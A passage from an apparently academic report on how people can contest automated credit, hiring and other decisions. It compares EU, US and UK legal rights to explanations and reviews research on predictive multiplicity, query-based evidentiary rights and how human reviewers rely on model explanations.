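Even after December 2027, the amended act will cover a high-risk system already in use by then only if its design later changes significantly. According to the regulation's preamble, the date of the first unit counts, so later copies of an unchanged system are exempt too. A lender that introduced its model in November 2027 and never significantly changed its design could apparently use it for years without having to give anyone an explanation under Article 86. But credit models need regular updating, and it isn't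 clear when retraining one would count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

Enforcement is unsettled too. National market surveillance authorities are supposed to supervise most of these systems, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that several member states had yet to appoint theirs. A legal opinion on the website of Austria's social affairs ministry discusses how affected people could enforce Article 86 themselves and claim damages under data protection and equal treatment law.

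### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act applies to credit decisions whether a person or a model makes them. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, a lender has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses credit, it must either include the reasons or tell the applicant that they can request them within 60 days. The reasons must be specific, so the lender cannot just say that the applicant failed its internal standards or did not reach the required score.

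The official commentary also forbids leaving out a principal reason. A lender has to disclose a factor it scored even if the applicant would not see how it relates to repaying a loan. This rule matters for the district, which may seem irrelevant to the applicant.

Even so, a notice that gives two reasons may omit the district, depending on which applicants the lender uses for comparison. The lender does not have to say how much each factor counted or what change would have been enough for approval. The act also gives no right to have a person review the refusal.

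The regulation's sample form has boxes for "length of residence" and "temporary residence", but none for living in a particular district. A lender that ticked the nearest box would break the rules, because the form's instructions don't allow a lender to give the closest listed reason in place of the one it actually used.

The CFPB applied these rules to complex models in two circulars. The first, from 2022, said a lender could not use a model if it was too complex for the lender to identify specific reasons. The CFPB withdrew it in May 2025 along with dozens of other guidance documents. The second, from 2023, warned lenders against relying on the sample form's list. For example, if a lender cut someone's credit limit because of what they had bought, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

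The duty to give specific reasons comes from the act, not the circulars, and the rule against ticking the nearest box is in Regulation B. Withdrawing the circulars removed a clear statement that complexity is no defence, but it did not create an exception for complex models. The CFPB's 2026 rule on disparate impact could not abolish the duty either, because only Congress can change the act. Applicants can sue for their losses and for punitive damages of up to $10,000, and federal regulators can also take action.

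The Fair Credit Reporting Act adds rights if the lender relied on a credit report. The lender must name the agency that supplied the report and, if it used a credit score, disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it. The applicant can then get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors, which the agency normally has to investigate within 30 days. A dispute would help if the report lists three years of credit history when it should list seven, but it would not help with the district, since the address is correct and the applicant objects to how the lender used it.

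### Scores for job applicants

US federal law gives rejected job applicants no general right to reasons, but the Fair Credit Reporting Act also covers reports that outside companies compile for employers. An employer must get the applicant's permission for such a report, and must give them a copy and a summary of their rights before rejecting them because of it.

In January 2026 two job seekers sued Eightfold AI, a company that ranks applicants for employers, in a California court. They argue that its 0-to-5 scores are consumer reports under this act and a similar state law. Eightfold says it works with data that candidates choose to share or that its customers provide. The main question is whether the company assembles and evaluates information about people for others to use, as a credit agency does, or only supplies employers with software.

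If the job seekers win, rejected applicants could see what a scoring company holds about them and correct mistakes. A win would not entitle them to an explanation of how the model reached the score, and it would not help people rejected by a model that the employer built and ran itself.

### State laws in California and Colorado

California's privacy regulator has adopted rules on automated decisions in areas such as lending, housing, education, jobs and health care. Businesses that already use such systems have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They must tell people before using a system to make a decision about them and, on request, explain the system's logic and how they used its output to reach the decision. People can opt out in some cases, but a business often doesn't have to offer an opt-out if it lets them appeal to a human reviewer. The business may withhold trade secrets.

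These rules cover only technology that replaces or nearly replaces human decision-making. More importantly for the loan example, California's privacy act exempts personal data covered by the federal financial privacy law, which includes most of a lender's data on its applicants. The refused loan applicant would therefore probably get nothing from these rules, though a job applicant might get quite a lot.

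Colorado's 2024 AI law, SB 24-205, set out broader rights, but the state postponed it and then replaced it with SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the 2024 law, an organisation that made an unfavourable decision about someone's loan, job, home or similar matter would have had to tell them the principal reasons, how much the AI system contributed, what data it used and where that data came from. The person could have corrected wrong data and appealed, with human review if technically feasible. Only the state's attorney general could have enforced the law.

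### Due process and secret formulas

The US Constitution forbids the government from depriving people of life, liberty or property without due process of law. Due process can include a right to the information needed to challenge an automated decision, but this constitutional requirement does not bind private lenders.

The school district in Houston, Texas, used scores calculated by the software company SAS to evaluate teachers and sometimes to end their employment. The scores were meant to measure how much each teacher had improved their students' test results. SAS treated its method as a trade secret, and neither the teachers nor the district could reproduce a score. The district also told teachers that it would not correct an individual score, because recalculating it would be expensive and could change other teachers' scores.

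The teachers' union sued, and in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court let its claim about fair procedure go to trial but rejected its other constitutional claims. The court accepted that SAS could keep its method secret, but said that if this made a fair challenge impossible, the remedy could be to stop the district from using the scores to dismiss teachers. The case settled before trial, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores the teachers could not verify.

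In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice has the trade secret sent to an authority or court that can weigh it, and the decision stands in the meantime. The Houston court did not order the secret disclosed but questioned the decision itself. The Houston approach gives an organisation a stronger reason to choose a system it can explain, but such a lawsuit is a lot to expect of one person.

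Other courts have been more tolerant of secrecy. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a risk score from a program called COMPAS when sentencing a defendant, although the program's developer would not reveal how the inputs were weighted. The court noted that the defendant could check much of the information behind the score and that the score could not be the deciding factor. It also required written warnings about the program's limits, including its possible unfairness to minorities.

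### The United Kingdom after the 2025 act

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since relaxed it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new provisions, in force since February 2026. An organisation may now make significant decisions automatically on almost any lawful ground, though stricter conditions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. For example, a lender that uses income, debts, credit history and address does not need to show that automation is necessary for the contract.

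The safeguards apply to every significant decision made without meaningful human involvement. The organisation must give the person information about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The act does not expressly require this information to include the reasons. The person can seek those through the right of access, which still covers meaningful information about the logic involved. UK courts may take *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* into account but do not have to follow it.

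In a dispute about access, the act lets a court inspect the information, without showing it to the person, before deciding whether they are entitled to it. This resembles the EU procedure for trade secrets, except that the act does not require the organisation to hand over the information on its own initiative.

In the UK, the lender must also tell the refused applicant if it relied on information from a credit reference agency, and name the agency. The applicant can complain to the lender and then, free of charge, to the Financial Ombudsman Service. The Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, handles complaints about the data protection rights.

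### The regimes compared

The most important question for the refused applicant is whether they would learn that the lender used the district. Only the US notice could reveal this without a request, and only if the lender includes its reasons in the notice and its method ranks the district among the principal ones. In the EU, an applicant who asks should learn that the lender used the address, wherever it would rank. The table shows what each law would give this applicant as of December 2026.

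| Law | Decisions covered | What the applicant receives | What they can then demand | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR | Significant decisions by computer alone, including scores on which a lender draws strongly | On request, an explanation of the logic and the data used | Human intervention; a chance to respond and contest | Data protection authorities; courts |
| EU: Consumer Credit Directive | Most consumer loans, if any part of the credit assessment is automated | Notice of the automated processing; an explanation on request | A review by a person | National authorities |
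| EU: AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decisions based on listed high-risk systems | Probably nothing before December 2027 | An explanation only | Market surveillance authorities |
| US: Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Credit refusals, whoever or whatever decides | Within 30 days, specific reasons or notice of the right to them | The reasons, if the notice left them out | Federal regulators; courts |
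| US: Fair Credit Reporting Act | Refusals based on a credit report | The agency's name, and any credit score used | A free report; correction of errors | Federal and state authorities; courts for some breaches |
| California: privacy rules | Significant decisions with little or no human involvement | Probably nothing, because of the exemption for financial data | Probably nothing | State privacy agency; attorney general |
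| US: due process | Government decisions | Nothing from a private lender | Nothing from a private lender | Courts |
| UK: GDPR as amended in 2025 | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision; an explanation of the logic on request | Human intervention; a chance to respond and contest | Information Commissioner; courts |

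## What evidence can overturn a decision

EU and UK law lets people contest an automated refusal but does not specify what they have to show. Huang and Grote distinguish the standard for triggering a review from the standard for overturning the decision. The first requires only a serious possibility of error, while the second depends on the law and on practice in the field. The evidence need not be an explanation. For example, a report that the model was very uncertain about the applicant could help to trigger a review.

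### Explanation plus common sense

Wachter and colleagues expected counterfactuals to help people contest decisions by telling them which facts had affected the outcome. In 2018 Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas suggested how this could work. A person compares the explanation with what they already know about the world, and a mismatch points to a mistake.

Freiesleben and colleagues trained a model on German credit records. It refused an applicant who asked for a loan of 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. LIME also gave loan size a positive weight. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that this evidence is not enough to reverse the refusal, although the applicant seems to have a good complaint. Asking for more money should not make someone a safer borrower.

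### What counts as a wrong decision

Freiesleben and colleagues base their argument on the decision-maker's own aims. A lender wants to lend to people who will repay, so refusing an applicant who would have repaid is factually wrong. They call such a decision normatively incorrect.

A lender cannot know in advance whether an applicant will repay, so it has to decide how much risk to accept. Suppose it lends only to people with more than a 90 per cent chance of repaying. A refusal is wrong on the evidence, or epistemically incorrect, if the applicant's true details give them a chance above 90 per cent. That chance is the rate at which people with those details actually repay, which may differ from the model's estimate.

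A refusal can be justified by the evidence even if the applicant would have repaid. For example, a lender's rule may require it to refuse everyone with the same details, even though 85 in 100 of them would repay. Freiesleben and colleagues ask when a lender should reverse a decision by its own standards, because most disputes never reach a court and the applicant has to persuade the lender. They leave aside objections that the rule itself is too strict.

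### What a clash with common sense proves

Freiesleben and colleagues pair three rules of thumb with three kinds of explanation:

- Very similar people should get the same decision. A counterfactual conflicts with this if a tiny change reverses the decision.
- A change for the better should not lower someone's chances. LIME conflicts with this if an input's weight has the wrong sign.
- Some facts are enough to settle a decision. An anchor conflicts with this if it settles the decision the other way.

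These rules have exceptions. A lender can treat applicants aged 17 and 18 differently because only the 18-year-old can sign a binding contract. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that even when the rule holds, a conflicting counterfactual shows only that the model decides wrongly somewhere close to the applicant's case. A conflicting anchor shows the same if it overlaps enough with the rule. A conflicting LIME explanation shows less. If it fits the model closely, it shows only that the model's estimate is off somewhere nearby.

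One of their counterexamples describes each applicant by a single rating from 0 to 1, which equals their true chance of repaying. The lender wants to approve everyone rated at least 0.5, but its faulty model approves people rated between 0.25 and 0.75. It therefore refuses someone rated 0.20 and approves someone rated 0.26. Because the two are almost identical, the first person has reason to suspect a mistake. However, the refusal was correct, and the mistake was approving the second person, who has only a 26 per cent chance of repaying.

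If two people should get the same decision and the model treats them differently, one of the two decisions must be wrong, and that is specific enough to justify a review. The proofs are sound, but Freiesleben and colleagues underrate this evidence when they call it a very weak signal, arguing that most models make errors somewhere.

The rule that similar people should get the same decision is a weak basis for overturning one. Any pass mark separates someone just below it from someone just above it, and if every such pair deserved the same decision, everyone would deserve the same decision. An applicant who was refused a loan but would have been approved for a larger one has a better argument, because a pass mark does not explain why the riskier request would have succeeded.

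### Wrong data

Freiesleben and colleagues consider three other kinds of evidence strong enough to reverse a decision: errors in the data, facts the model did not use, and disagreement between equally good models.

Errors in the data are the simplest. Suppose the refused applicant in the loan example has a debt ratio of 23 per cent, and the lender recorded 35. The correct score is

0.02 × 40 − 0.03 × 23 + 0.10 × 3 − 0.40 = 0.01

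instead of −0.35, so the lender should approve the loan. Freiesleben and colleagues' theorem about such cases assumes that the model decides correctly when it has the right data. No real model always does, but a lender that used this as a defence would be calling its own model unreliable. If it applies the model to everyone else despite its flaws, it should apply it to this applicant's true details too.

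Corrections can also count against the applicant. If the review found an income of 39 instead of 40, the score would fall to −0.01 and the refusal would stand. An applicant therefore has good reason to check the whole record before asking for a correction.

Counterfactuals are an unreliable way to find these errors. Huang and Grote describe Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because it has the wrong debt ratio for her. A counterfactual exposes the mistake only if it gives a ratio she already meets. In the loan example, an applicant whose true ratio is 23 would be surprised to read that 23.3 would have been enough, but would learn nothing about the error if told they needed an income of 57.5. Huang and Grote recommend asking people to confirm their records instead.

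### Overlooked facts

If a school accuses a student of cheating based on a program's output, the student might have handwritten notes and early drafts that the program did not use. Freiesleben and colleagues call such facts "overruling evidence" if adding them would change which decision the evidence supports. Overruling evidence is often the closest anyone can get to showing that a decision was factually wrong.

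The argument for considering new facts is that beliefs should rest on all the available evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a theorem that an ideal model with extra inputs makes, on average, no more factually wrong decisions than one without them. However, their proof works only if the pass mark is a 50 per cent chance. Suppose 200 applicants look identical and 184 of them would repay. A lender with a 90 per cent pass mark approves them all and makes 16 mistakes. New facts then divide the applicants into one group of 100 in which 99 would repay and another in which 85 would. The lender now refuses the second group and makes 86 mistakes, of which one is a bad loan and 85 are mistaken refusals.

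The lender still has a reason to consider new facts, even though doing so may not reduce the number of mistakes. A 90 per cent pass mark makes sense if a bad loan costs nine times as much as refusing a good borrower. If each mistaken refusal counts as 1 and each bad loan as 9, considering new facts reduces the total cost of mistakes from 144 to 94.

The lender rarely has a model that includes the new fact, so the applicant has to explain why it matters and negotiate with the lender. Applicants will mostly submit facts that help them, so a reviewer should also ask about facts that might not.

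Huang and Grote discuss a similar ground for challenge, which they call failure to generalise. If a model is 95 per cent accurate, a person challenging its prediction has to argue that they probably belong to the 5 per cent it gets wrong. In their example, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and that his risk would not be high if he were not vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, which can cause anaemia and fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron, so this reasoning does not apply to him.

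The counterfactual identifies the pattern to challenge, but Yaojun needs some medical knowledge to see what is wrong with it. His diagnosis is a good reason for a review but does not show that the prediction is wrong, because thalassaemia can itself cause anaemia and fatigue.

### Equally good models that disagree

Predictive multiplicity occurs when equally accurate models give different decisions for the same person. It arises partly because developers make choices that hardly affect overall accuracy, such as the random seed used in training. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) compares such choices to the developer flipping a coin.

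Suppose the lender retrains its model many times, varying the seed and the sample of past loans, and picks 20 equally good versions at random. For one applicant, 13 refuse and 7 approve. If approval is right on the evidence, 13 models are wrong. If refusal is right, 7 are wrong. Either way, at least 7 of the 20 are wrong about this applicant, so a model picked at random has at least a 0.35 chance of being wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that this reasoning holds in general, under these assumptions:

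- The applicant's data are correct.
- The lender's model is in effect a random draw from those that the same training process could have produced.
- The lender has no good reason to think its model is better than the others.

The 20 models are only a sample. If 7 of them approve, the share of all possible models that would approve could plausibly be from 15 to 59 per cent. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) call this measure the conflict ratio in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, and found that a few hundred models can be enough to estimate it. In a test on artificial data with known conflict ratios, 200 models trained on resampled data came close to the true values. Models trained on identical data missed much of the disagreement, even when there were 10,000 of them.

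However, a lender could object to how Frohnapfel and colleagues chose their comparable models. Their main experiments included models up to 10 percentage points less accurate than the best one. A lender whose model is right 78 per cent of the time does not have to treat a model that is right 68 per cent of the time as equally good.

### Whether the lender must accept the inference

Even if the assumptions hold and the lender accepts the theorem, it can still defend the refusal. The 0.35 figure is the chance of error for a randomly chosen model before anyone has seen its decision, but the lender's model has already refused the applicant. If refusal is right, all 13 models that refused are right, including the lender's. The applicant therefore cannot conclude that this refusal has at least a 35 per cent chance of being wrong.

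The lender could also remove the disagreement by having the models vote. If 35 per cent of all possible models would approve the applicant, a majority of 101 randomly chosen models would do so less than once in 1,000 times. The lower bound would fall from 0.35 to below 0.001, even though the lender had learned nothing new about the applicant. Models that agree can still be wrong, since models trained on the same records can make the same mistakes.

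Repayment records would be better evidence. The lender could find past borrowers on whom the models disagreed in a similar way and check how many repaid. If 95 per cent did, refusing such people breaks the lender's own 90 per cent rule, but if 80 per cent did, the refusal is reasonable. These records may not be representative, because they cover only people the lender approved.

Disagreement between models is therefore a good reason to review a decision, but not enough on its own to reverse it. Frohnapfel and colleagues likewise recommend human oversight when models disagree a lot about a case. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) cites an argument by Creel and Hellman that an isolated arbitrary decision is not inherently wrong, unless the person has some other right that makes arbitrariness matter. On this view, an applicant who can try another lender has a weaker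 complaint than a prisoner whose parole depends on one model.

When similarly accurate models disagree about a person, Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, would resolve the doubt in the person's favour. They studied RisCanvi, a program that prisons in Catalonia use to assess the risk of reoffending, and trained 78 similarly accurate models to replace it. Two models picked at random gave the same prediction for 91 per cent of people, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70 per cent. Similar accuracy alone guarantees much less agreement. Singh and Castillo proved a bound under which models that are each wrong a third of the time might agree on only about 55 per cent of people. Most of the disagreement among the 78 models was about people close to the threshold.

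Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the models produces. Compared with a single model of the same type, this reduced the share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged from 43 to 28 per cent, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17 to 31 per cent. Their main argument for the rule is that the assessments can lead to punishment, where the law traditionally gives the accused the benefit of the doubt.

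The case for such a rule is weaker in lending, since a loan that someone cannot repay may harm the borrower as well as the lender. The rule also becomes more lenient as the number of models grows, because a single approval would be enough for a loan whether there were 20 models or 200.

### Decisions based on a forbidden input

An applicant who complains of discrimination does not have to show that they would have repaid the loan. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately exclude such ethical objections from their analysis, so their theorems leave open whether counterfactuals can help applicants raise them.

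Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a man with bipolar disorder who could not get low-skilled service jobs because of personality tests. His case depends on the counterfactual that he would have got an interview with better test results. He cannot blame the tests if that is false, and even if it is true, he still has to show that his condition lowered his results and has little bearing on the work. Behm had reports from past jobs to support this, but another applicant with the same counterfactual might not. A counterfactual such as "if you had been white, you would have got an interview" might be enough by itself, though it would not prove that the model disadvantages a whole group.

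Testing one attribute at a time can miss discrimination. A system might reject a Black woman's application, and still reject it if only her race is changed to white or only her sex to male, but accept it if both are changed. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, because the number of alternatives grows from 31 with five two-valued attributes to 1,023 with ten.

Recourse advice is unlikely to help with such complaints, which often concern something the person cannot change. It may also fail to expose a data error, because a counterfactual does that only if it describes something that is already true.

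### Letting people choose the tests

Huang and Grote propose letting affected people submit several altered versions of their case to the model, and Freiesleben and colleagues also recommend this. With such access, Behm could have tested his suspicions about the personality test, instead of being told that a PhD would have got him the job. The refused loan applicant could learn from two queries that either a debt ratio of 23 or an address outside district D would have been enough for approval.

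Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, proposes turning such access into a set of evidentiary rights, which would let people test a decision without going to court. They would work as follows:

1. After an unfavourable decision, the person has 30 days to request access to the version of the model that made it.
2. They can submit up to 50 altered versions of their case. For each one they see the score, its margin of error and how it ranks against other people's.
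3. They have grounds for appeal if a change that should not matter turns a refusal into an approval or moves their ranking by more than 15 percentile points. Smaller shifts count close to the pass mark.
4. The organisation then has to justify the difference. If it has not kept the model, the presumption favours the applicant.

Stewart's thresholds only trigger an appeal, and an adjudicator decides whether the organisation's reasons are good enough. Someone also has to decide which changes to an application should not affect the decision. Stewart's standard tests for credit include different ways of writing an address, but not a different address. A loan applicant would have to propose testing a different address and persuade the adjudicator that the test was relevant.

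Stewart also examined 168 legal and regulatory disputes about algorithms. Of the disputes that had ended, challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 where they had access to evidence and in 1 of the 11 where they did not. Among those with access, the quality of the organisation's explanation made almost no difference to success. Stewart warns that challengers with stronger cases may be more likely to obtain evidence, and does not claim that access caused the success.

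The comparison is even weaker than this warning suggests. Stewart included settlements and formal findings published by regulators, which count as successes by definition. Stewart also counted challengers as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, which is easier for people with strong cases.

Access to evidence also does not help if the law rejects the type of claim. Six cases against online platforms failed despite full access because Section 230, a US law, protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The loan applicant could have a similar problem because the 2026 federal credit rule no longer recognises disparate impact.

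### Objections

Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that training additional models and answering applicants could be expensive. The lender would need to train the models only once for all its applicants. Stewart estimates that 4 per cent of people with active credit dispute their credit reports each year. If the same share of the lender's 3,000 refused applicants asked for access, those 120 people would make at most 6,000 queries in total, fewer than the 8,000 applications the lender has already scored. Staff time would cost more than computing. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that an organisation that cannot afford to support challenges may be wrong to automate the decision at all.

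**Copying the model.** Stewart argues that 50 queries are too few to reconstruct a typical model with 10 to 50 inputs, but they are enough for simple models of that size if the lender returns exact scores. An applicant who knows their own score could work out the whole loan formula in four queries by changing one input at a time, and a weighted sum with 50 inputs in 50 queries. Returning only "approve" or "refuse" would reveal less, but would also hide score changes that do not cross the pass mark. A combination of several hundred decision trees is much harder to copy. Huang and Grote add that queries can reveal private information about other people, and that already privileged people may be better at using what they learn to get favourable decisions.

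**The burden on laypeople.** Huang and Grote compare the affected person to a patient who knows their own habits but not which one is causing their headaches. They suggest providing case workers who know the law and the model, and so know what to ask, as a doctor does. Stewart proposes running 10 to 15 standard queries automatically and reporting the results in plain language, so most people would only have to request the test and read the report. This seems cheaper than providing case workers, but standard tests are unlikely to reveal something as particular as Yaojun's diagnosis.

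Requiring a model to reconsider an application 50 times with different details holds it to a stricter standard than a loan officer, who does not have to do this. Stewart replies that a model can repeat the same error in thousands of cases, that no one can cross-examine it, and that it is easier to test precisely than a person. The last point is the most convincing, since an officer who saw the same file twice would remember it. Civil rights groups also test people where they can, and in the US they have long sent matched pairs of home seekers to landlords to detect discrimination.

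These replies are less useful when a loan officer makes the final decision with a model's help. Huang and Grote exclude such cases because the applicant would also need to know how the officer used the model's output. The officer might have corrected a bad recommendation or misused a good one, and the applicant cannot tell which by querying the model.

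## How human reviewers use explanations

Many organisations have a person check the model's output, either before every decision or after someone complains. Unlike an auditor, who can look for a fault across many cases, this reviewer has to judge a single output. Organisations often show the reviewer an explanation next to the recommendation, hoping that odd reasons will reveal a wrong answer. In most experiments so far, explanations have changed how often people agree with a model without making them better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

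### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Reviewers over-rely on a model when they accept its wrong outputs, and under-rely on it when they reject its right ones. Suppose the lender's model is right on 80 of 100 applications, and three loan officers each review all 100.

| | Officer A | Officer B | Officer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts a right output | 75 | 64 | 80 |
| Rejects a right output (under-reliance) | 5 | 16 | 0 |
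| Accepts a wrong output (over-reliance) | 5 | 16 | 20 |
| Rejects a wrong output | 15 | 4 | 0 |
| Agrees with the model | 80 | 80 | 100 |
| Correct final decisions | 90 | 68 | 80 |

How often a reviewer agrees with a model does not measure over-reliance or under-reliance. Officers A and B agree with the model equally often, but A corrects 15 of the model's 20 mistakes. B rejects one output in five, whether it is right or wrong, and so makes worse decisions than the model alone.

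A rise in accuracy can also be misleading. If officer C would have got 70 applications right without help, following the model blindly raises that to 80. An explanation that persuaded C to do so would look like a success, even though C corrected none of the model's errors.

A lender can rarely fill in such a table from its own records, because it doesn't know which refused applicants would have repaid. It can instead plant test files, some with a known error, such as a debt ratio that contradicts the applicant's bank statements, and some without errors. If every test file contained an error, an officer who rejected everything would get a perfect result.

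### Explanations and agreement

Early experiments seemed to show that explanations improve decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the models in those experiments were much better at the task than the people. Anything that makes people agree with such a model will raise their accuracy. In one experiment, people recognised fake hotel reviews 51 per cent of the time alone and 75 per cent of the time with a model's help, but the model alone did so 87 per cent of the time.

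Bansal and colleagues chose tasks at which people and models were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the model 84 per cent. People who saw the model's answer and its estimate of how likely it was to be right reached 89 per cent. When LIME also highlighted the words behind the answer, accuracy was no better, at 88 per cent.

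When the model was wrong, explaining its answer lowered people's accuracy in two of the three tasks. The exception was the book reviews, where most of the model's mistakes were on reviews that people found easy. Participants learned after each answer whether they had been right, so they may have noticed these mistakes and trusted the model less.

The researchers also tried highlighting evidence for the opposite answer whenever the model was unsure. People then agreed with the model less often in those cases, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly. Someone who starts to doubt a recommendation still has to work out the right answer.

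Results for loans are similar. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked 288 people to decide eight loan requests with no help, with a prediction alone, or with one of four kinds of explanation. Counterfactuals made people more accurate but feature attributions did not, although participants found counterfactuals harder to understand. The improvement came mainly from people following the model more often when it was right, which a lender would welcome but which does little for an applicant whom the model has wrongly refused.

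### Perceived fairness and actual outcomes

An explanation can make a model seem fairer without changing any of its outputs. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) showed 600 people 14 short biographies and asked whether each described a professor or a teacher. The model's recommendations were wrong for six of the biographies, and all six errors followed gender stereotypes. It labeled three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

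One group saw no explanation. The other two saw LIME highlights from two different models that gave identical recommendations. One model relied on job-related words, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and the other on words associated with gender, such as "husband" and "dance".

| | No explanation | Job-related words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final decisions | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
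| Perceived fairness of the model, from 1 to 5 | Not asked | 3.53 | 2.54 |

The differences in accuracy were small enough to be due to chance. Perceived fairness differed by one point, although both models made the same mistakes about the same people. Participants who thought the model least fair overrode 52 per cent of its recommendations, compared with 31 per cent among those who thought it fairest. The additional overrides were no better targeted at the model's mistakes, because participants rejected more correct recommendations as well as more wrong ones.

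Without explanations, people mistook 41.3 per cent of female professors for teachers, but only 21.9 per cent of male professors. The gendered highlights halved this gap, partly because people misjudged more of the men, while the job-related highlights widened it. Whether the smaller gap is an improvement depends on whether the goal is equal error rates or fewer people misjudged.

In the loan example, a lender could probably make its model seem fairer by giving officers an explanation that includes income and debts but leaves out the district, without changing any recommendations. Even an explanation that contains no information about the model may have this effect. Schoeffer and colleagues cite an experiment in which people trusted such explanations about as much as real ones. They also cite research in which people's objections to a model's use of race or sex changed once they learned that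 removing it could make outcomes worse for a disadvantaged group. Surveying people about a model's fairness therefore can't replace counting its wrong decisions in each group.

### Bias that runs through a proxy

Many proxies are less obvious than "husband", which clearly indicates gender. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) gave 350 people loan applications based on records from the lending website Prosper. They added an invented gender to each record so that women repaid on time less often than men. One model received the gender, and another received the applicant's college instead, which was sometimes a women's college. Among the ten applicants each participant saw in a round, the model predicted that 40 per cent of the women and 60 per cent of the men would repay on time.

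Attributions helped participants notice that the model was unfair when it used applicants' gender, but not when it used their college. In both cases, participants who saw attributions accepted fewer women than those who did not. Some adopted the model's judgement as their own; one wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college".

After the first round, the researchers told everyone that the model had failed the four-fifths rule, and told some participants which colleges had mostly female students. Those who had attributions for the college model then accepted more women in the second round. Without attributions, learning about both the bias and the colleges made participants think the model was less fair but did not make their decisions more equal. Participants with both attributions and this information did not make significantly fairer decisions than those with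 neither, so the information mainly undid the harm that the attributions had caused.

Attributions also raised participants' measured accuracy, but accuracy can be misleading here. The researchers had built the lower repayment rate for women into the data, so people who followed the model's bias could match the data better. A lender whose records reflect past discrimination could likewise mistake bias for good judgment if it evaluated its loan officers by accuracy alone.

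### Professionals in hiring and lending

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public, but in 2023 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports the experiment. Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers within a time limit and decided how much of a loan to pay back. Professionals earned more if the applicants they picked had done well.

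About a third of the professionals worked without a model. Another third had a "fair" model that did not use gender or nationality, and the rest had a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. Both models came with a LIME-based grade for each of the applicant's characteristics. The researchers told users of the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Despite this warning, professionals were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. They followed neither closely. Even when a model graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the model.

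The models still influenced the professionals' choices. Professionals without a model favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared, and with the generic model, it became a preference for men. The fair model did not reduce bias by nationality. Professionals' own preferences also affected their choices as much with a model as without one, so removing gender and nationality from a model does not stop them from influencing the final decision.

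Everyone who had a model also saw the grades, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the explanations. But explanations, professional experience and an explicit warning together were not enough to prevent discrimination. In later interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override a model and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

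### Doctors and written rationales

Written rationales have had more encouraging results. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. Some radiologists worked alone. The others saw either only GPT-4's diagnosis, a list of its five most likely diagnoses with brief reasons, or its step-by-step reasoning. Those who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis.

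They also got better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80 per cent of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75 per cent when it gave only a diagnosis. The reasoning still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted statistically for whether the advice was correct, but it had no significant effect when they compared only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong. That comparison leaves out the cases where the format made the most difference to the advice, so it too leaves open whether the reasoning helped apart from improving the advice.

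Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors spot GPT-4's errors, but their figures for over-reliance barely support this. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice in 30.4 per cent of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6 per cent with a diagnosis alone. With a list of five possible diagnoses, they followed the wrong first choice in 80 per cent of cases, although one might expect alternatives to encourage doubt. GPT-4 made mistakes on partly different cases in each format, so some of these mistakes may have been harder to spot than others.

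Heatmaps have added little to doctors' accuracy. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent when they saw a model's prediction. Adding a heatmap raised it to 88.5 per cent, but this further gain was not significant.

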